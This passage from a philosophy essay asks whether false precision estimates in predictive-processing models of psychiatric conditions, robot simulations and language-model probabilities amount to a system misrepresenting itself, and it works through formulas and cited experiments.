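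### Is trust in a warning light a belief about a belief?

On an ordinary reading of the example, the driver has one belief about a light and another about an engine, and neither belief is about the other. Her trust in the light supports her belief about the engine without being about that belief. Similarly, a juror may think a defendant is guilty because she thinks a witness is honest, but her opinion of the witness is still only about the witness. The driver could also trust the light before she had any view about the engine.

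But Adams and colleagues count any probability distribution as a belief. In hierarchical inference, the mean and precision of a distribution are unknown, so a system can have an expectation about a precision. They consider such beliefs about beliefs inevitable. However, a distribution can describe something other than a belief. A meteorologist who estimates how much July rainfall varies from year to year has an expectation about the precision of a distribution, but her estimate is about rain. Likewise, the likelihood describes how signals scatter when a sound comes from a particular place. The prior is closer to what Adams and colleagues have in mind, because it is the listener's own expectation.

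Their example works better if the light stands for a signal inside the brain. They say that a patient may have no trouble forming predictions or prediction errors, and that the problem is how the brain uses them. The brain would then trust one of its own signals too much. If that signal is a representation, an estimate of its reliability might be a metarepresentation, a representation about another representation.

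Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, sets a fairly strict test for meta-representation. The correctness condition of one representation must involve a representational property of another, such as its content, and merely concerning the other representation is not enough. A 2014 commentary with the same title gives the example of a price tag. Someone who remarks that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is talking about its form, while someone who remarks that it is lower than last week is talking about its content.

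Whether an estimate of the light's reliability passes this test depends on what it measures. An estimate of how much the current in the light's wire fluctuates would be about the light's form, while an estimate of how often the light indicates overheating when the engine is cool would be about whether what the light indicates is true, which is a representational property. The formula for combining a prior with a signal seems to require the second kind. It subtracts the expected location from the signal, which makes sense only if the signal also indicates a location. The signal's precision then describes how close the indicated locations are to the real ones.

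An estimate of a signal's precision could therefore count as metarepresentation whenever the signal represents something. An estimate only about the wind that blows a bag of coins off course in Fang and Piray's game would not count, because the wind represents nothing.

### Sorting the clinical cases

The proposed errors in the clinical models concern very different things.

| Proposed error | Where the models propose it | What the estimate would be false of |
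|---|---|---|
| Volatility estimate too high | Autism | The environment |
| Sensory precision too high | Autism and psychosis | The surroundings, sense organs and nerves together |
| Precision of heartbeat signals too low | Depression, anxiety and related disorders | The path from the heart to the brain |
| Precision of an expected symptom too high | Functional disorders | The brain's own expectation about a part of the body |
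| Precision of high-level priors too low | Psychosis | The brain's own expectations about the world |

Only the errors in the last two rows are about the system's own predictions. A mistake about heartbeat signals is about the person's body rather than her mind.

Sensory precision is a mixed case because it depends on noise from both outside and inside the body. Suppose fog and a person's own nerve cells add equal amounts of noise to her visual signals. If the fog lifts and her brain does not raise its precision estimate, the mistake seems to be about the air. If a drug makes her nerve cells less noisy and her brain again does not raise the estimate, the mistake seems to be about her nerves, even though the value is the same in both cases. A brain that stores only the total has no separate estimate of either source of noise, so a clinician who found the value too low could not say that the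 patient's brain had misjudged itself.

Even the precision of a prediction is partly about the world. In the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, it reflects both what the system has not yet learned and how much the system expects the world to change. Overestimating volatility affects only the expected change. The system would be wrong about how much it knows only if it misjudged what it has not yet learned.

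### What a learned variance depends on

The way a system learns a precision might show what the precision is about. Under the learning rules already described, the estimated variance settles on the mean squared prediction error, whatever caused the errors. If the signals scatter around their mean with a variance of σ², and the system's predictions always miss that mean by b, then

mean squared prediction error = σ² + b²

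With a noise variance of 1 and a constant bias of 2, the learned variance is 1 + 4 = 5. The system therefore estimates a precision of 0.2 for signals whose actual precision is 1, mostly because of its own inaccuracy.

A constant bias should not normally last. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* describes a simple animal that judges the size of food from the light the food reflects. The size it expects settles on the average of the sizes it has inferred. Similarly, a system that always misses in the same direction can learn to correct itself. The bias would persist only if the system could not change the part of its model that causes it. Errors that vary in direction are harder to remove. If the predictions vary around the right value with a variance of 4, independently of the noise, the learned variance is again 5.

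The learned value thus depends on how accurate the system is, but a measurement can depend on something without representing it. A car's speedometer counts the turns of the wheels. Worn tyres make the wheels smaller, so they turn more often at the same speed and the speedometer reads too high. The reading depends on tyre wear, but it is still a reading of speed, and a false one. In the same way, 0.2 could be a false estimate of the noise in the signals, even though it depends on the system's accuracy. But it could also be a true estimate of how far the system's predictions miss. We need a reason to assign the value one of these contents rather than the other.

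### Do prediction errors represent predictions?

Shea gives such a reason for a related signal. In experiments by Schultz and colleagues, which the 2014 commentary describes, monkeys learned that a sound or flash came about a second before a squirt of juice. Midbrain dopamine neurons fired more when juice arrived without the cue. When the cue came first, they responded to the cue and not to the juice. When the cue came but the juice did not, their firing dropped when the juice was due. The neurons seem to signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Pleasure in the juice cannot explain this pattern of firing.

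In a simple model of this kind of learning, V is the expected reward, r the reward received and α the learning rate:

δ = r − V

new V = V + αδ

If a monkey expects 4 drops and gets 6, δ is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, its expectation rises to 4.2.

Shea argues that δ has both indicative and imperative content. The indicative content is that the expected reward differs from the current feedback by a certain amount, and the imperative content is to revise the expectation in proportion. Since the indicative content concerns what another representation represents, δ passes his test. The monkey doesn't need a concept of representation or of its own mind for this, because Shea is discussing non-conceptual representations, which need only correctness or satisfaction conditions.

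A δ of 2 makes more sense as a signal that the monkey's expectation was 2 drops of juice too low than as a signal only about the juice, meaning that the reward was 2 drops above average. Suppose that a cue always leads to 6 drops and that a monkey which is still learning expects 4. When it gets 6, δ is 2. If this meant that the reward was 2 drops above the average for that cue, it would be false, because the average is 6. If it means that the expectation was 2 drops too low, it is true, and this explains why learning from it improves the monkey's expectation.

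A sceptic might instead accept that δ has imperative content but deny that it has indicative content, so that δ is only a command to raise the expectation. The command is appropriate only because the expectation is too low, but a command can depend on a fact without stating it. For example, a sergeant who orders soldiers to take cover because of gunfire has not described the gunfire. This objection is harder to dismiss, and the answer depends on whether one accepts a theory of content on which a signal's success conditions can give it a truth condition.

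Work on metacognitive feelings, such as the sense that one is about to remember a name, offers a different deflationary approach. The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) questions whether metacognition has to involve a second-order representation, one that is about the meaning of another. *How does metacognition work?* describes a mechanism that might not need one. Brain activity during a task has features such as onset, intensity and coherence, and a lasting lack of coherence predicts failure. The brain could therefore predict how well it will do without inspecting the content of its own states.

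An estimate can be based on one thing and be about another. A woman who notices her friend blushing may conclude that what he has just said is false. Her evidence is the colour of his face, but her conclusion is about what he said. Likewise, if the brain estimated precision from the coherence of its activity, the estimate would not have to be about the form of that activity. The brain could use coherence as evidence that its answer will be wrong, and wrongness is a representational property.

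A precision estimate may also fall between a first-order process and a second-order belief. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea argues that neither of these adequately explains what makes reasoning more than one thought causing another. He attributes the difference to a feeling that the conclusion follows, which he classes as procedural metacognition. A precision estimate could similarly regulate how the brain moves from evidence to conclusion without being a belief about either.

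Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, accepts that prediction errors are about something but denies that they represent it. She starts from Brian Skyrms's view that a signal's content is how it changes probabilities. If fire and rain are equally likely at first, and smoke raises the probability of fire to 0.9 and lowers that of rain to 0.1, those two changes are the smoke signal's content. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that an organism needs to know how things stand now, not how far the probabilities have moved. Predictive coding suggests an answer, since a receiver that already has the prediction needs only the difference between it and the actual state.

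Figdor concludes that prediction errors are evaluations, which a system uses to adjust itself, and that evaluations differ from representations in their function and standard of success. If she is right, an error signal can be about a prediction without being a metarepresentation. A brain that sent an error of 2 when the real mismatch was 1 would still be making a mistake, because it would revise its prediction too far. On her view, though, the brain would have evaluated its prediction badly without representing it falsely, and the argument for self-representation needs a false representation.

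### From prediction errors to precision

Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument to predictive processing. They acknowledge that researchers have identified the dopamine signals in the brain, whereas the error signals of a predictive hierarchy remain hypothetical. A predictive hierarchy is also more complex than the reward model, which stores one expected value for each action, because it contains models of how causes in the world produce sensations. Pain and Mann therefore take a prediction error to be about the prediction, not the model that produced it. Its content is that the prediction was wrong by a certain amount, which explains why revising the model in response makes later predictions more accurate.

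They consider the objection that their account gets things in the wrong order. A model depends on error signals for its accuracy, but those signals are about its predictions, so the first-order representation seems to depend on a representation of it. They reply that a model has content because its structure resembles the causal structure of the world, perhaps only roughly at first and thanks to innate priors. It needs error signals to stay accurate, but not to have content, much as resetting a slow clock improves its accuracy but does not make it a clock.

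Pain and Mann do not apply this account to precision, but it seems easy to extend. A prediction error concerns how far one prediction missed. A precision estimate could concern how far predictions of that kind usually miss, which would make it a generalisation about the system's own mistakes. A system cannot foresee the direction of its next error, or it would already have corrected the prediction, but it can estimate the typical size of its errors.

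The case of the reward signal suggests testing the reading by asking what content would explain why using the estimate succeeds or fails. Suppose a listener hears sounds from places scattered around 0 with a variance of 1, but she expects them to be centred on 2 and cannot correct this. Her signals have a noise variance of 1. The squared difference between her signals and her expectation averages 6, of which 1 comes from the scatter of the sounds, 1 from noise and 4 from her bias. If her expectation were centred correctly, the average would be 2. Her brain could ignore the excess, or attribute it to noisy signals or to a poor expectation.

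| How her brain treats the excess error | Precision of the prior | Precision of the signal | Weight on the signal | Average squared error of her answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| Attributes it to noise in the signal | 1 | 0.2 | 1/6 | 3.50 |
| Attributes it to her expectation | 0.2 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |

If her brain attributes the excess to noise, it relies more on the biased expectation that caused the errors, and her answers get much worse. This harm is easier to explain if the 0.2 in the second row is a false estimate of the signal's precision, which is actually 1. The 0.2 could also be described as a true estimate of how far her predictions miss the signals after allowing for the ordinary scatter of the sounds, but then it would be puzzling that accurate information does so much harm. Like the speedometer reading, the estimate depends on an inaccuracy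 elsewhere in the system but is not about that inaccuracy.

The correct precision for her prior, by contrast, depends on the content of her expectation, as Shea's test requires. Sounds scatter around 0 with a precision of 1, so if the estimate were only about the sounds, 1 would be correct and 0.2 would be false. Yet she does best with 0.2, a variance of 5, which matches how far the sounds fall from 2, where she expects them. If she expected them at 1 instead, the best variance would fall to 2 without any change in the sounds. So the estimate is not only about the sounds, even though 2 is a place in the room and the sounds are a certain distance from it.

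Shea's argument therefore seems to carry over to the precision of priors, but it does not seem to show that an estimate of signal precision is about the system's predictions. This makes the weak-prior model of psychosis and the 2012 account of functional disorders better cases of self-misrepresentation, because in both the faulty estimate concerns one of the brain's own expectations. The accounts of autism that start from sensory precision or volatility fit less well.

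### A state that represents itself

Same-order theories of consciousness require more than metarepresentation, because they hold that a conscious state must represent itself. Uriah Kriegel, the philosopher who has done most to develop this approach, requires the state to represent itself non-derivatively, specifically and essentially. Non-derivatively means that its content doesn't depend on someone's interpretation, unlike the meaning of a written sentence. Specifically means that it is about that particular state. The thought that all thoughts are brief fails this condition because it is about a group that includes it. Essentially means that the state represents itself as itself. If a man wonders what his last thought before falling asleep will be, and then falls asleep, his thought fails this condition because he didn't realise it was about itself.

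Posterior precision belongs to the belief it describes, which makes it look like the best candidate, but a belief can have a certain precision without representing that it does. In the worked example, the system that overrated its signal ended with a belief centred on 8 with a variance of 0.2. This belief cannot be wrong about having that variance, just as a sentence in small print cannot be mistaken about the size of its letters, because neither represents the feature in question. Self-description can be false, as in "This sentence has nine words", but a state can be wrong about itself only if what it represents about itself can differ from how it is.

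An estimate of a signal's precision can be wrong, but it would be wrong about the signal, not about itself. The brain might also contain a separate estimate of how uncertain its own beliefs are, which could be wrong too. But that estimate would be a higher-order state representing a lower-order one, which same-order theories are meant to avoid.

This makes it hard to treat precision as a way for a system to represent its own states and get them wrong. A belief's own precision seems unable to misdescribe the belief's spread, and any precision estimate that can be false seems to describe something else.

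One possible answer is that posterior precision concerns the accuracy of the system's own belief. When a system overestimates how reliable its signals are, its beliefs are less accurate than their precision implies, so the precision belongs to the belief and can be wrong.

This reply is too quick, because the standard we use to assess a belief need not be part of what the belief is about. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on days when it rains only 40% of the time is badly calibrated, but her forecasts are still about rain, not about her own accuracy. Similarly, a precise belief about a sound's location implies that the sound probably came from within a narrow range. If such ranges are often wrong, the system has misrepresented where sounds come from, but it need not have represented anything about its own accuracy.

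The case that a precision estimate is about the system itself would be stronger if the system used the estimate as information about its own belief. Pain and Mann describe an experiment by Kiani and Shadlen in which monkeys watched moving dots and looked at a target on the left or right to indicate the direction, earning a drink if they were correct. They could also choose a central target that always gave about 80% of the full reward, and they chose it more often when the dots were harder to judge. Uncertainty could guide these choices without the monkeys representing how unreliable their own judgements were. A monkey that represented nothing but a 60% chance of a drink on the right should also choose the central target, because a certain 80% of the reward is better than a 60% chance of all of it.

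The reply is stronger if the precision is a distinct part of the belief. Suppose a cartographer surveys a coast poorly and draws two maps of it. One represents the coast vaguely, as a broad blur. The other has a sharp line and a note in the margin that the map is accurate to within 50 metres. The note is part of the map and is about the map, and it is false if the line is 200 metres out. Kriegel allows for something like this in a later version of his theory, where a conscious state has two parts and represents itself because one part represents the other, provided that the two are properly integrated.

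Whether the brain's precision is a property of its representations or a separate estimate about them is partly an empirical question. If a population of neurons encodes a whole distribution at once, the precision is only the distribution's width. In the model of Granier and colleagues, by contrast, each prediction comes with a separate estimate of how far it is likely to miss, and that estimate can be false. Of the models, this one comes closest to what same-order theories require, although Kriegel would still ask whether the prediction and the precision estimate form a single state and whether that state represents itself as itself.

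If every prediction that carries its own precision represented itself in the required sense, same-order theories would imply that all such predictions are conscious. But predictive hierarchies contain these predictions at every level, including those that guide reflexes and regulate the heart, and many of them are presumably unconscious. A same-order theorist would need to find another difference between a conscious percept and the predictions that control a reflex, so precision would be at most part of the explanation of why the percept is conscious.

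### Confidence in patients

People clearly represent their own judgements when they report how likely they are to be right. If false precision estimates distort self-representation at this level, patients' reported confidence should be unusual. Faivre and colleagues tested this in a small 2021 study in which people with schizophrenia and healthy participants judged which way dots were moving, then rated their confidence. The patients' ratings distinguished their correct answers from their mistakes about as well as the healthy participants' ratings did. In a larger meta-analysis from the same year, Rouy and colleagues found that people with schizophrenia judged their own performance less well on average than healthy participants did, but the difference was smaller in studies where both groups performed the task equally well.

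Results for functional disorders also vary. Bègue and colleagues (2018) found no clear impairment when a small group of patients with functional motor symptoms judged their own visually guided movements, but Verrel and colleagues found impaired metacognition of voluntary movement.

A person could have a false precision estimate and still show the preserved confidence that Faivre and colleagues measured. Suppose a listener has to say whether each sound came from the left or the right of 0, and her prior and her signals each have an actual precision of 1. A signal of 1 should make her 76% sure that the sound came from the right, and a signal of 0.2 should make her 56% sure. If her brain uses a precision of 4 for the signals, these figures rise to 96% and 64%. But she gives the same answers and is still more confident about the first signal than the second, so her ratings would separate correct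 answers from mistakes just as well as if her brain used the correct precision.

The error would appear only in her overall level of confidence. Her answers would be right 75% of the time in both cases, but her average confidence would rise from 75% to 88%. If her brain instead gave her prior a precision of 0.25, as the weak-prior model might suggest, her average confidence would be about 79%. Detecting so small a difference would require many trials and a confidence scale that patients and healthy people use in the same way. The error would be easier to detect if the noise varied from trial to trial without warning. A brain that did not adjust its precision estimates would then be too confident on noisy trials and not confident enough on clear ones, so its confidence would be a worse guide to which answers were correct.

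If patients' confidence were well calibrated even in such a test, their precision estimates for the task might be correct. Alternatively, the estimates might be false, but people might judge their confidence from other information, such as how long they took to decide. Adams and colleagues allow for this second possibility. But the more they rely on it, the less their "metacognitive" fault resembles a patient's mistake about her own mind, because she could have a false estimate in her visual system and still be right about how well she sees.

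## What happens when an artificial network is given the wrong precision?

Nobody can directly read the precision that a patient's brain assigns to a signal, and the signal's actual noise is often just as hard to measure. Some artificial neural networks, however, have an explicit variable for variance, the inverse of precision. An experimenter can read this variable, change it by a chosen amount and see what happens. If she also generates the signals, she knows how noisy they are.

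### A robot with disturbed connections

An early robot experiment used a network with no such variable. Yamashita and Tani (2012), in *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia*, simulated schizophrenia in a humanoid robot. A recurrent network, whose units feed their activity back into the network, produced the robot's sequences of movements. The robot had to move a block up and down three times if it was on the left, and backwards and forwards three times if it was on the right. An experimenter switched the block's position at unpredictable moments.

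The network had 30 fast units, which handled the details of movement, and 10 slow units, which put movements in order. Two more units represented what Yamashita and Tani call the robot's intention, meaning its current task. The network continually predicted the angles of the robot's joints and the position of the block. When its recent predictions were wrong, it adjusted the intention units to reduce the error, so moving the block would normally make the robot switch tasks.

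Yamashita and Tani then added random noise to the connections between the slow and fast units. With mild noise, the robot's behaviour still looked normal, but its prediction errors occasionally rose although nothing around it had changed. These errors sometimes switched the intention units as if the block had moved. With noise three times as strong, the robot froze in one posture or repeated the same action many times. Yamashita and Tani compare the unexplained errors to delusional mood, and the unprompted switching to some patients' feeling that an outside force affects their actions.

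The errors were spurious only in that no outside event caused them. The network calculated them correctly, because its predictions really had missed. The disturbed connections had made those predictions less reliable, but the network went on revising its intention as readily as before. A network that also estimated the usual size of its errors could have learned to give them less weight. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when predictions become less reliable, and is only indirect evidence about false estimates of reliability.

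### Learning a mean and a variance

A network can learn how large its errors are likely to be if it has two outputs for each quantity it predicts, a mean μ and a variance σ². For a target value y, training then minimises the loss

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

This is half the free energy given earlier for a single prediction error, with σ² in place of 1/π. A larger variance makes the first term smaller and the second term larger. If the error is 2, for example, the loss is 2.00 with a variance of 1, 1.19 with a variance of 4 (the squared error), and 1.51 with a variance of 16.

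Training can nevertheless leave the variance much too high. The loss corrects the mean with a strength of (y − μ)/σ², so a high variance weakens the correction of a bad prediction. Suppose a network predicts simple sounds with errors of about 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, and complicated sounds with errors of about 2 and a variance that has risen to 4. The simple sounds now correct the mean with a strength of 0.1/0.01 = 10, and the complicated ones with a strength of only 2/4 = 0.5, so training mostly refines predictions that are already good. If the complicated sounds are actually no noisier than the simple ones, the network is representing its own failure to learn them as noise in the sounds.

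The variance can also become too low. A large network may memorise its training examples, including their noise, so its errors on them approach zero. The loss then keeps falling as the variance shrinks, and the network becomes far too confident about new examples.

Unfamiliar inputs cause false confidence in a different way. The loss depends only on the training examples, so it does not constrain the variance predicted for other inputs. Suppose that in training the variance falls from 1 to 0.25 as the loudness of a sound rises from 0 to 1. A network that extends this exponential trend will predict a variance of about 0.001 at a loudness of 5, which it has never encountered. The predicted variance does not include uncertainty about what the network has not learned, whereas the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter has a separate term for this.

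### A robot with the wrong variance

Idei, Murata and colleagues (2018), in *A Neurorobotics Simulation of Autistic Behavior Induced by Unusual Sensory Precision*, trained a recurrent network with this loss. It predicted a mean and a variance for each of a robot's eight joint angles and each of a ball's two coordinates. The robot learned four games, such as waiting for a ball on its right and returning it. Two units again represented the robot's intention. While the robot played, the network revised these units when it mispredicted the ball's position, dividing each error by the predicted variance.

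After training the network, Idei and colleagues multiplied or divided its estimated variance by about 55 or 3,000 and changed nothing else. When the variance was too high, errors had little effect on the network. In one trial, the robot played correctly until the experimenter changed the game. Its intention units then hardly changed, and it eventually froze. When the variance was too low, even ordinary noise in the ball's movement could produce huge weighted errors. The intention units changed rapidly, often in the wrong direction, and then got stuck, so the robot repeated a movement it had never learned.

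Idei and colleagues measured how often this happened by starting the robot with the intention for one game while the experimenter played another. They trained 10 networks from different random starting points and tested each 12 times at every level of variance. Abnormal movements were significantly more frequent at all four altered levels than at the learned one.

Opposite errors in precision can therefore produce similar behaviour. Van de Cruys and colleagues' theory of autism resembles the low-variance condition, but a clinician who saw only the robot's rigid behaviour could not tell whether its precision was too high or too low. The sizes of the weighted errors did differ between the conditions, so Idei and colleagues recommended measuring patients' prediction-error signals as well as their behaviour.

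Van de Cruys and colleagues had suggested that inflexible behaviour helps autistic people keep their prediction errors low, but the robot's errors could be larger after its intention got stuck than before. Idei and colleagues point out that the robot saw only the ball and not its own arms, so it had few ways to make its visual input more predictable.

The network's design may also have contributed to the rigidity. An intention unit's output is the hyperbolic tangent of its internal state, a curve that flattens at both ends. At an internal state of 3, a small change affects the output only about 1% as much as it would at zero, so even a large error may have little effect. Idei and colleagues observed that the internal states changed more slowly as they became large, and suggest that the network had settled on a poor local solution. If so, the low-variance robot made a mistake of inference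 as well as using a false variance, because a different intention would have fitted the ball better even under that variance.

The changes in variance were also very large. The experiment shows that a 55-fold error can cause rigidity, but a patient's precision might be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### Faults that develop through learning

Idei and colleagues imposed the wrong variance on a network that had already learned its task, whereas autism begins early in life. Later experiments introduced a different fault and let the network learn with it. Idei, Murata and colleagues (2020), in *Homogeneous Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability Induces Overfitting to Sensory Noise*, made the units of a robot's network uniformly excitable and found that the network developed excessive sensory precision. This may be the same failure as memorising, because a network that fits the noise in its training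 data makes small errors on that data and so learns too small a variance.

Idei, Murata and colleagues (2021) instead disrupted connections in a robot's neural network during learning, in *Paradoxical sensory reactivity induced by functional disconnection in a robot model*. Disrupting connections at the level of sensory processing led to low sensory precision, and the robot reacted too little to sensations. Faults in excitability or connections can thus cause false precision even when no one alters the precision directly.

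Learning can also produce low precision that is useful. In *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* (2022), robots learned beliefs about precision that attenuated their sensations, without being programmed to do so. Such a robot could help test Wiese's claim that healthy movement depends on a false estimate of precision. Researchers could record the noise in its sensors during movement and compare it with the precision its network had learned.

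Some newer robots do not estimate sensory variance at all. The network in *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025) assumes a variance of 1 for every sensation. Its free energy is

(½ × squared prediction error) + w × (divergence of the posterior from the prior)

*Modeling Autonomous Shifts Between Focus State and Mind-Wandering* (2024) calls w the meta-prior and notes that it strongly affects how such networks behave. For a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1, minimising this sum gives the signal a weight of 1/(1 + w). A w of 0.25 therefore gives a weight of 0.8, the same weight that resulted from underestimating the prior's precision in the worked example. *Turn-Taking Mechanisms in Imitative Interaction* accordingly treats the meta-prior as prior precision. It speculates that people with severe autism may be unable to adjust their meta-prior and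 so find it hard to take turns.

In *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (2026), a robot adjusts the influence of its prior while interacting with a person. It uses its recent errors in reconstructing its sensations to choose between several settings its designers defined in advance. However, small reconstruction errors did not guarantee that the robot would accurately predict the next part of the interaction.

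When a network has no precision variable, researchers have to infer its precision, much as they do with patients. Kojima, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026), in *Perceptual distortions in PredNet and quantification of top-down/bottom-up flow*, studied a network that predicts the next frame of a video. They regularly cleared the network's memory while training some versions but not others. The versions that kept their memory produced blurred, pale or overly bright images, particularly if training left out errors in the network's top layer. Giving these errors more weight reduced the distortions.

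Kojima and colleagues had no precision value to read, so they measured how closely each predicted image depended on input from the layer above and on errors from below. More weight on the top layer strengthened the dependence on the layer above. But they made this comparison in the versions whose memory they had cleared, and those versions rarely produced distorted images. In the most distorted versions, both kinds of dependence stayed high. The results therefore do not clearly show that too little influence from above caused the distortions.

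### Precision in predictive coding networks

Engineers also use predictive coding to train networks for tasks such as recognising images, but they usually leave out the precision estimates that the clinical models depend on. Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters*, report that nearly all deep networks of this kind give every error the same precision of 1. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026) is one example. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025), precision varies according to a hand-written rule meant to control how strongly the desired output influences the rest of the network. Such a rule can improve or worsen training, but the precisions it sets do not have to match any actual noise.

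Baskakovs and colleagues build a deep network from Hierarchical Gaussian Filters, in which each unit has a mean and a precision. If the higher units predict only the means of the lower ones, the precisions do not depend on how accurate the predictions are. In the simplest case, with a signal precision of 1 and an expected movement of v = 0.5, the posterior precision settles at 2 whether the predictions typically miss by 0.1 or by 10.

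Precision can respond to errors only if each unit has a second kind of parent unit, which tracks volatility and changes with the squared prediction errors. Baskakovs and colleagues included such units in one version of the network but switched off this kind of precision learning in their main tests of speed and performance. Their good results on a standard set of clothing images are therefore not evidence that learning precision from errors is useful.

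*Online Generalised Predictive Coding* (2026) comes closer to a test of false precision. The experimenters varied how much noise the model expected in its observations, but kept the noise it expected in the underlying process fixed. The ratio of the two expected precisions ranged from 1/50 to 50, and it affected the model's inferences so strongly that the paper reports results for each ratio separately.

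### Comparing networks with patients

In a network with a variance variable, an experimenter can read the variance assigned to a signal directly, without asking the network how confident it is or inferring its precision from its movements. She can therefore tell an overrated signal from an underrated prior, even though both give the signal the same weight.

An experimenter who changes a network's precision estimate does not automatically know the actual precision. In Idei and colleagues' experiment, a robot watched a real ball moved by a person. The researchers knew how far they had shifted the variance from its learned value, but not how noisy the ball's movement was. This hardly matters when the shift is a factor of 3,000, but it would matter for a small shift. A simulation with artificial noise avoids the problem because the experimenter sets the noise level.

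An experimenter can also restore the variance a network learned. In the 2018 study, the same 10 networks made fewer abnormal movements at their learned variance than at any altered variance. Since their connections were the same throughout, the altered variance must have caused the difference. Patients can't be tested in a comparable way, because a drug that changes precision will probably change other things too.

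Restoring the variance would be a less reliable test if the network had learned with the fault, because its connections would have adapted to the wrong precision and its behaviour might stay abnormal after the correction. The same might be true of patients who have had a condition for years. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* represents brain damage as a loss of precision. A partial loss makes the link between observations and their causes ambiguous, an ambiguity that further learning can in principle resolve, but after a total loss the model can no longer infer the causes.

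Restoring the value shows that the altered value caused the failure, but not that it did so because it failed to match the noise. To test this, an experimenter could leave the estimate alone and change the noise. In the worked example, the system that uses a precision of 0.25 for signals with an actual precision of 1 has an average squared error of 0.68, while the lowest possible error is 0.50. If the experimenter adds noise until the actual precision is 0.25, the error rises to 0.80, but no other weight would do better, and the system's confidence is now correct. If the mismatch was the original problem, a robot whose variance estimate has been raised should likewise do as well as possible once its camera is noisy enough to match the estimate.

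### Similar behaviour from different faults

In all these studies, the researchers introduced the fault themselves, so the results can show that the fault is enough to produce a certain behaviour, but not that patients have the fault. Lanillos, Oliva and colleagues (2019), in *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, criticise the field for concentrating on single, simplified effects that often depend on the type of network. They add that different biological causes can lead to the same condition, and that one cause can lead to different conditions.

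Two different faults, for example, made the robots freeze or repeat movements. Yamashita and Tani compared this behavior to schizophrenia, while Idei and colleagues compared it to autism. Lanillos and colleagues note that the movements of Yamashita and Tani's 2012 robot could also occur in autism. This kind of network may simply produce freezing and repetition when it can no longer adapt.

A program that behaves like a patient does not by itself show why the patient behaves that way. According to *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis*, Kenneth Colby wrote the program PARRY in 1972 to converse like a person with paranoia. At the time, many theorists thought that people became paranoid to protect themselves from shame by blaming others. PARRY's complaints of persecution are not evidence for that theory, just as a robot's rigid movements are not by themselves evidence for a theory about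 precision.

*Aberrant sense of agency induced by delayed prediction signals in schizophrenia* (2023) used a recurrent network to simulate judgements of whether one controls a moving object. Delaying the network's prediction signals reproduced the unusual judgements of patients with schizophrenia, but three other kinds of damage did not. This contrast favours a timing fault as the explanation for this symptom, though only among the faults tested and in one network.

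### What would the variable be false about?

Whether a wrong value in these networks is a misrepresentation depends on how the network sets and uses it. In the 2018 robot, training pushed the predicted variance towards the average squared error, and this variance determined how much the network revised its intention. The variance therefore plausibly has a correctness condition. It became false when Idei and colleagues altered it, and the network could not learn to correct the alteration because its connections no longer changed.

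If Idei and colleagues had instead reduced the intention units' learning rate by a factor of 55, errors in the predicted position of the ball would have had just as little influence on the robot's intention. The network's variance estimate would still have been correct, but the network would have responded to it wrongly. As with ketamine, a system's unresponsiveness does not show whether its estimate is false.

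The false variance seems to misrepresent the noise in the ball's movement rather than the robot's own predictions. When the game changes, a normal robot's prediction errors far exceed the variance it expects, which makes it revise its intention. If the variance rose to match these errors, the errors would change the intention less. The variance is useful because it matches the ordinary noise in the ball's movement, even while the predictions are badly wrong.

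*Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) contains a better candidate for self-reference. The paper concerns mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router sends each input to some of several smaller networks, called experts. To select reliable experts, the router also uses a running average of how widely each expert's prediction errors vary. This average should therefore rise if an expert gets worse because of bad training, even if the inputs are no noisier. It would then be false if it did not match the expert's reliability.

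| Network | What sets the precision | Can it be false? | What would it be false about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita and Tani's robot | Nothing; it has no precision variable | No | – |
| Idei and colleagues' 2018 robot | Training on prediction errors | Yes | Mainly the noise in the ball's movement |
| Robots with a fixed meta-prior | The designer | Probably not, because it works as a control setting | – |
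| Baskakovs and colleagues' network without volatility units | The structure of the network | Disputed, because errors do not correct it | The network's expectations, if anything |
| Baskakovs and colleagues' network with volatility units | Structure and squared prediction errors | Yes | The network's expectations and how fast things change |
| Mixture of experts with a running error variance | Each expert's recent errors | Yes | The reliability of the network's own parts |

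Even the mixture of experts would not satisfy a same-order theory of consciousness. The running average describes an expert's predictions, but it is not part of those predictions, and it does not describe itself. The average also does not account for which inputs the expert received, so an expert that handled the noisiest inputs as well as possible would still look unreliable.

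## Could a language model misjudge its own reliability in the same sense?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The usual design, the transformer, has no variable meant to hold the precision of a signal, unlike the robot networks that have an output for variance. Something else in the network might represent precision. To count as a precision estimate that can be false, it would need an actual reliability that it is supposed to match, a process that corrects it, and later processing that uses it, so that altering it changes behaviour.

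### The probability of the next token

For each possible next token, the network computes a score z, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1 in training. Users can later lower it to sharpen the distribution or raise it to flatten it. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 2, the more likely one has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2.

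If a language model gives a word a probability of 70%, the word should come next in about 70% of such cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, pushes its probabilities towards this standard. Suppose a model gives the texts it rates as most likely a combined probability of 80%, but they make up only 60% of real text. Scaling their probabilities down would reduce the training loss, and the slope of the loss equals the gap of 0.2. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end pretraining with a gap near zero.

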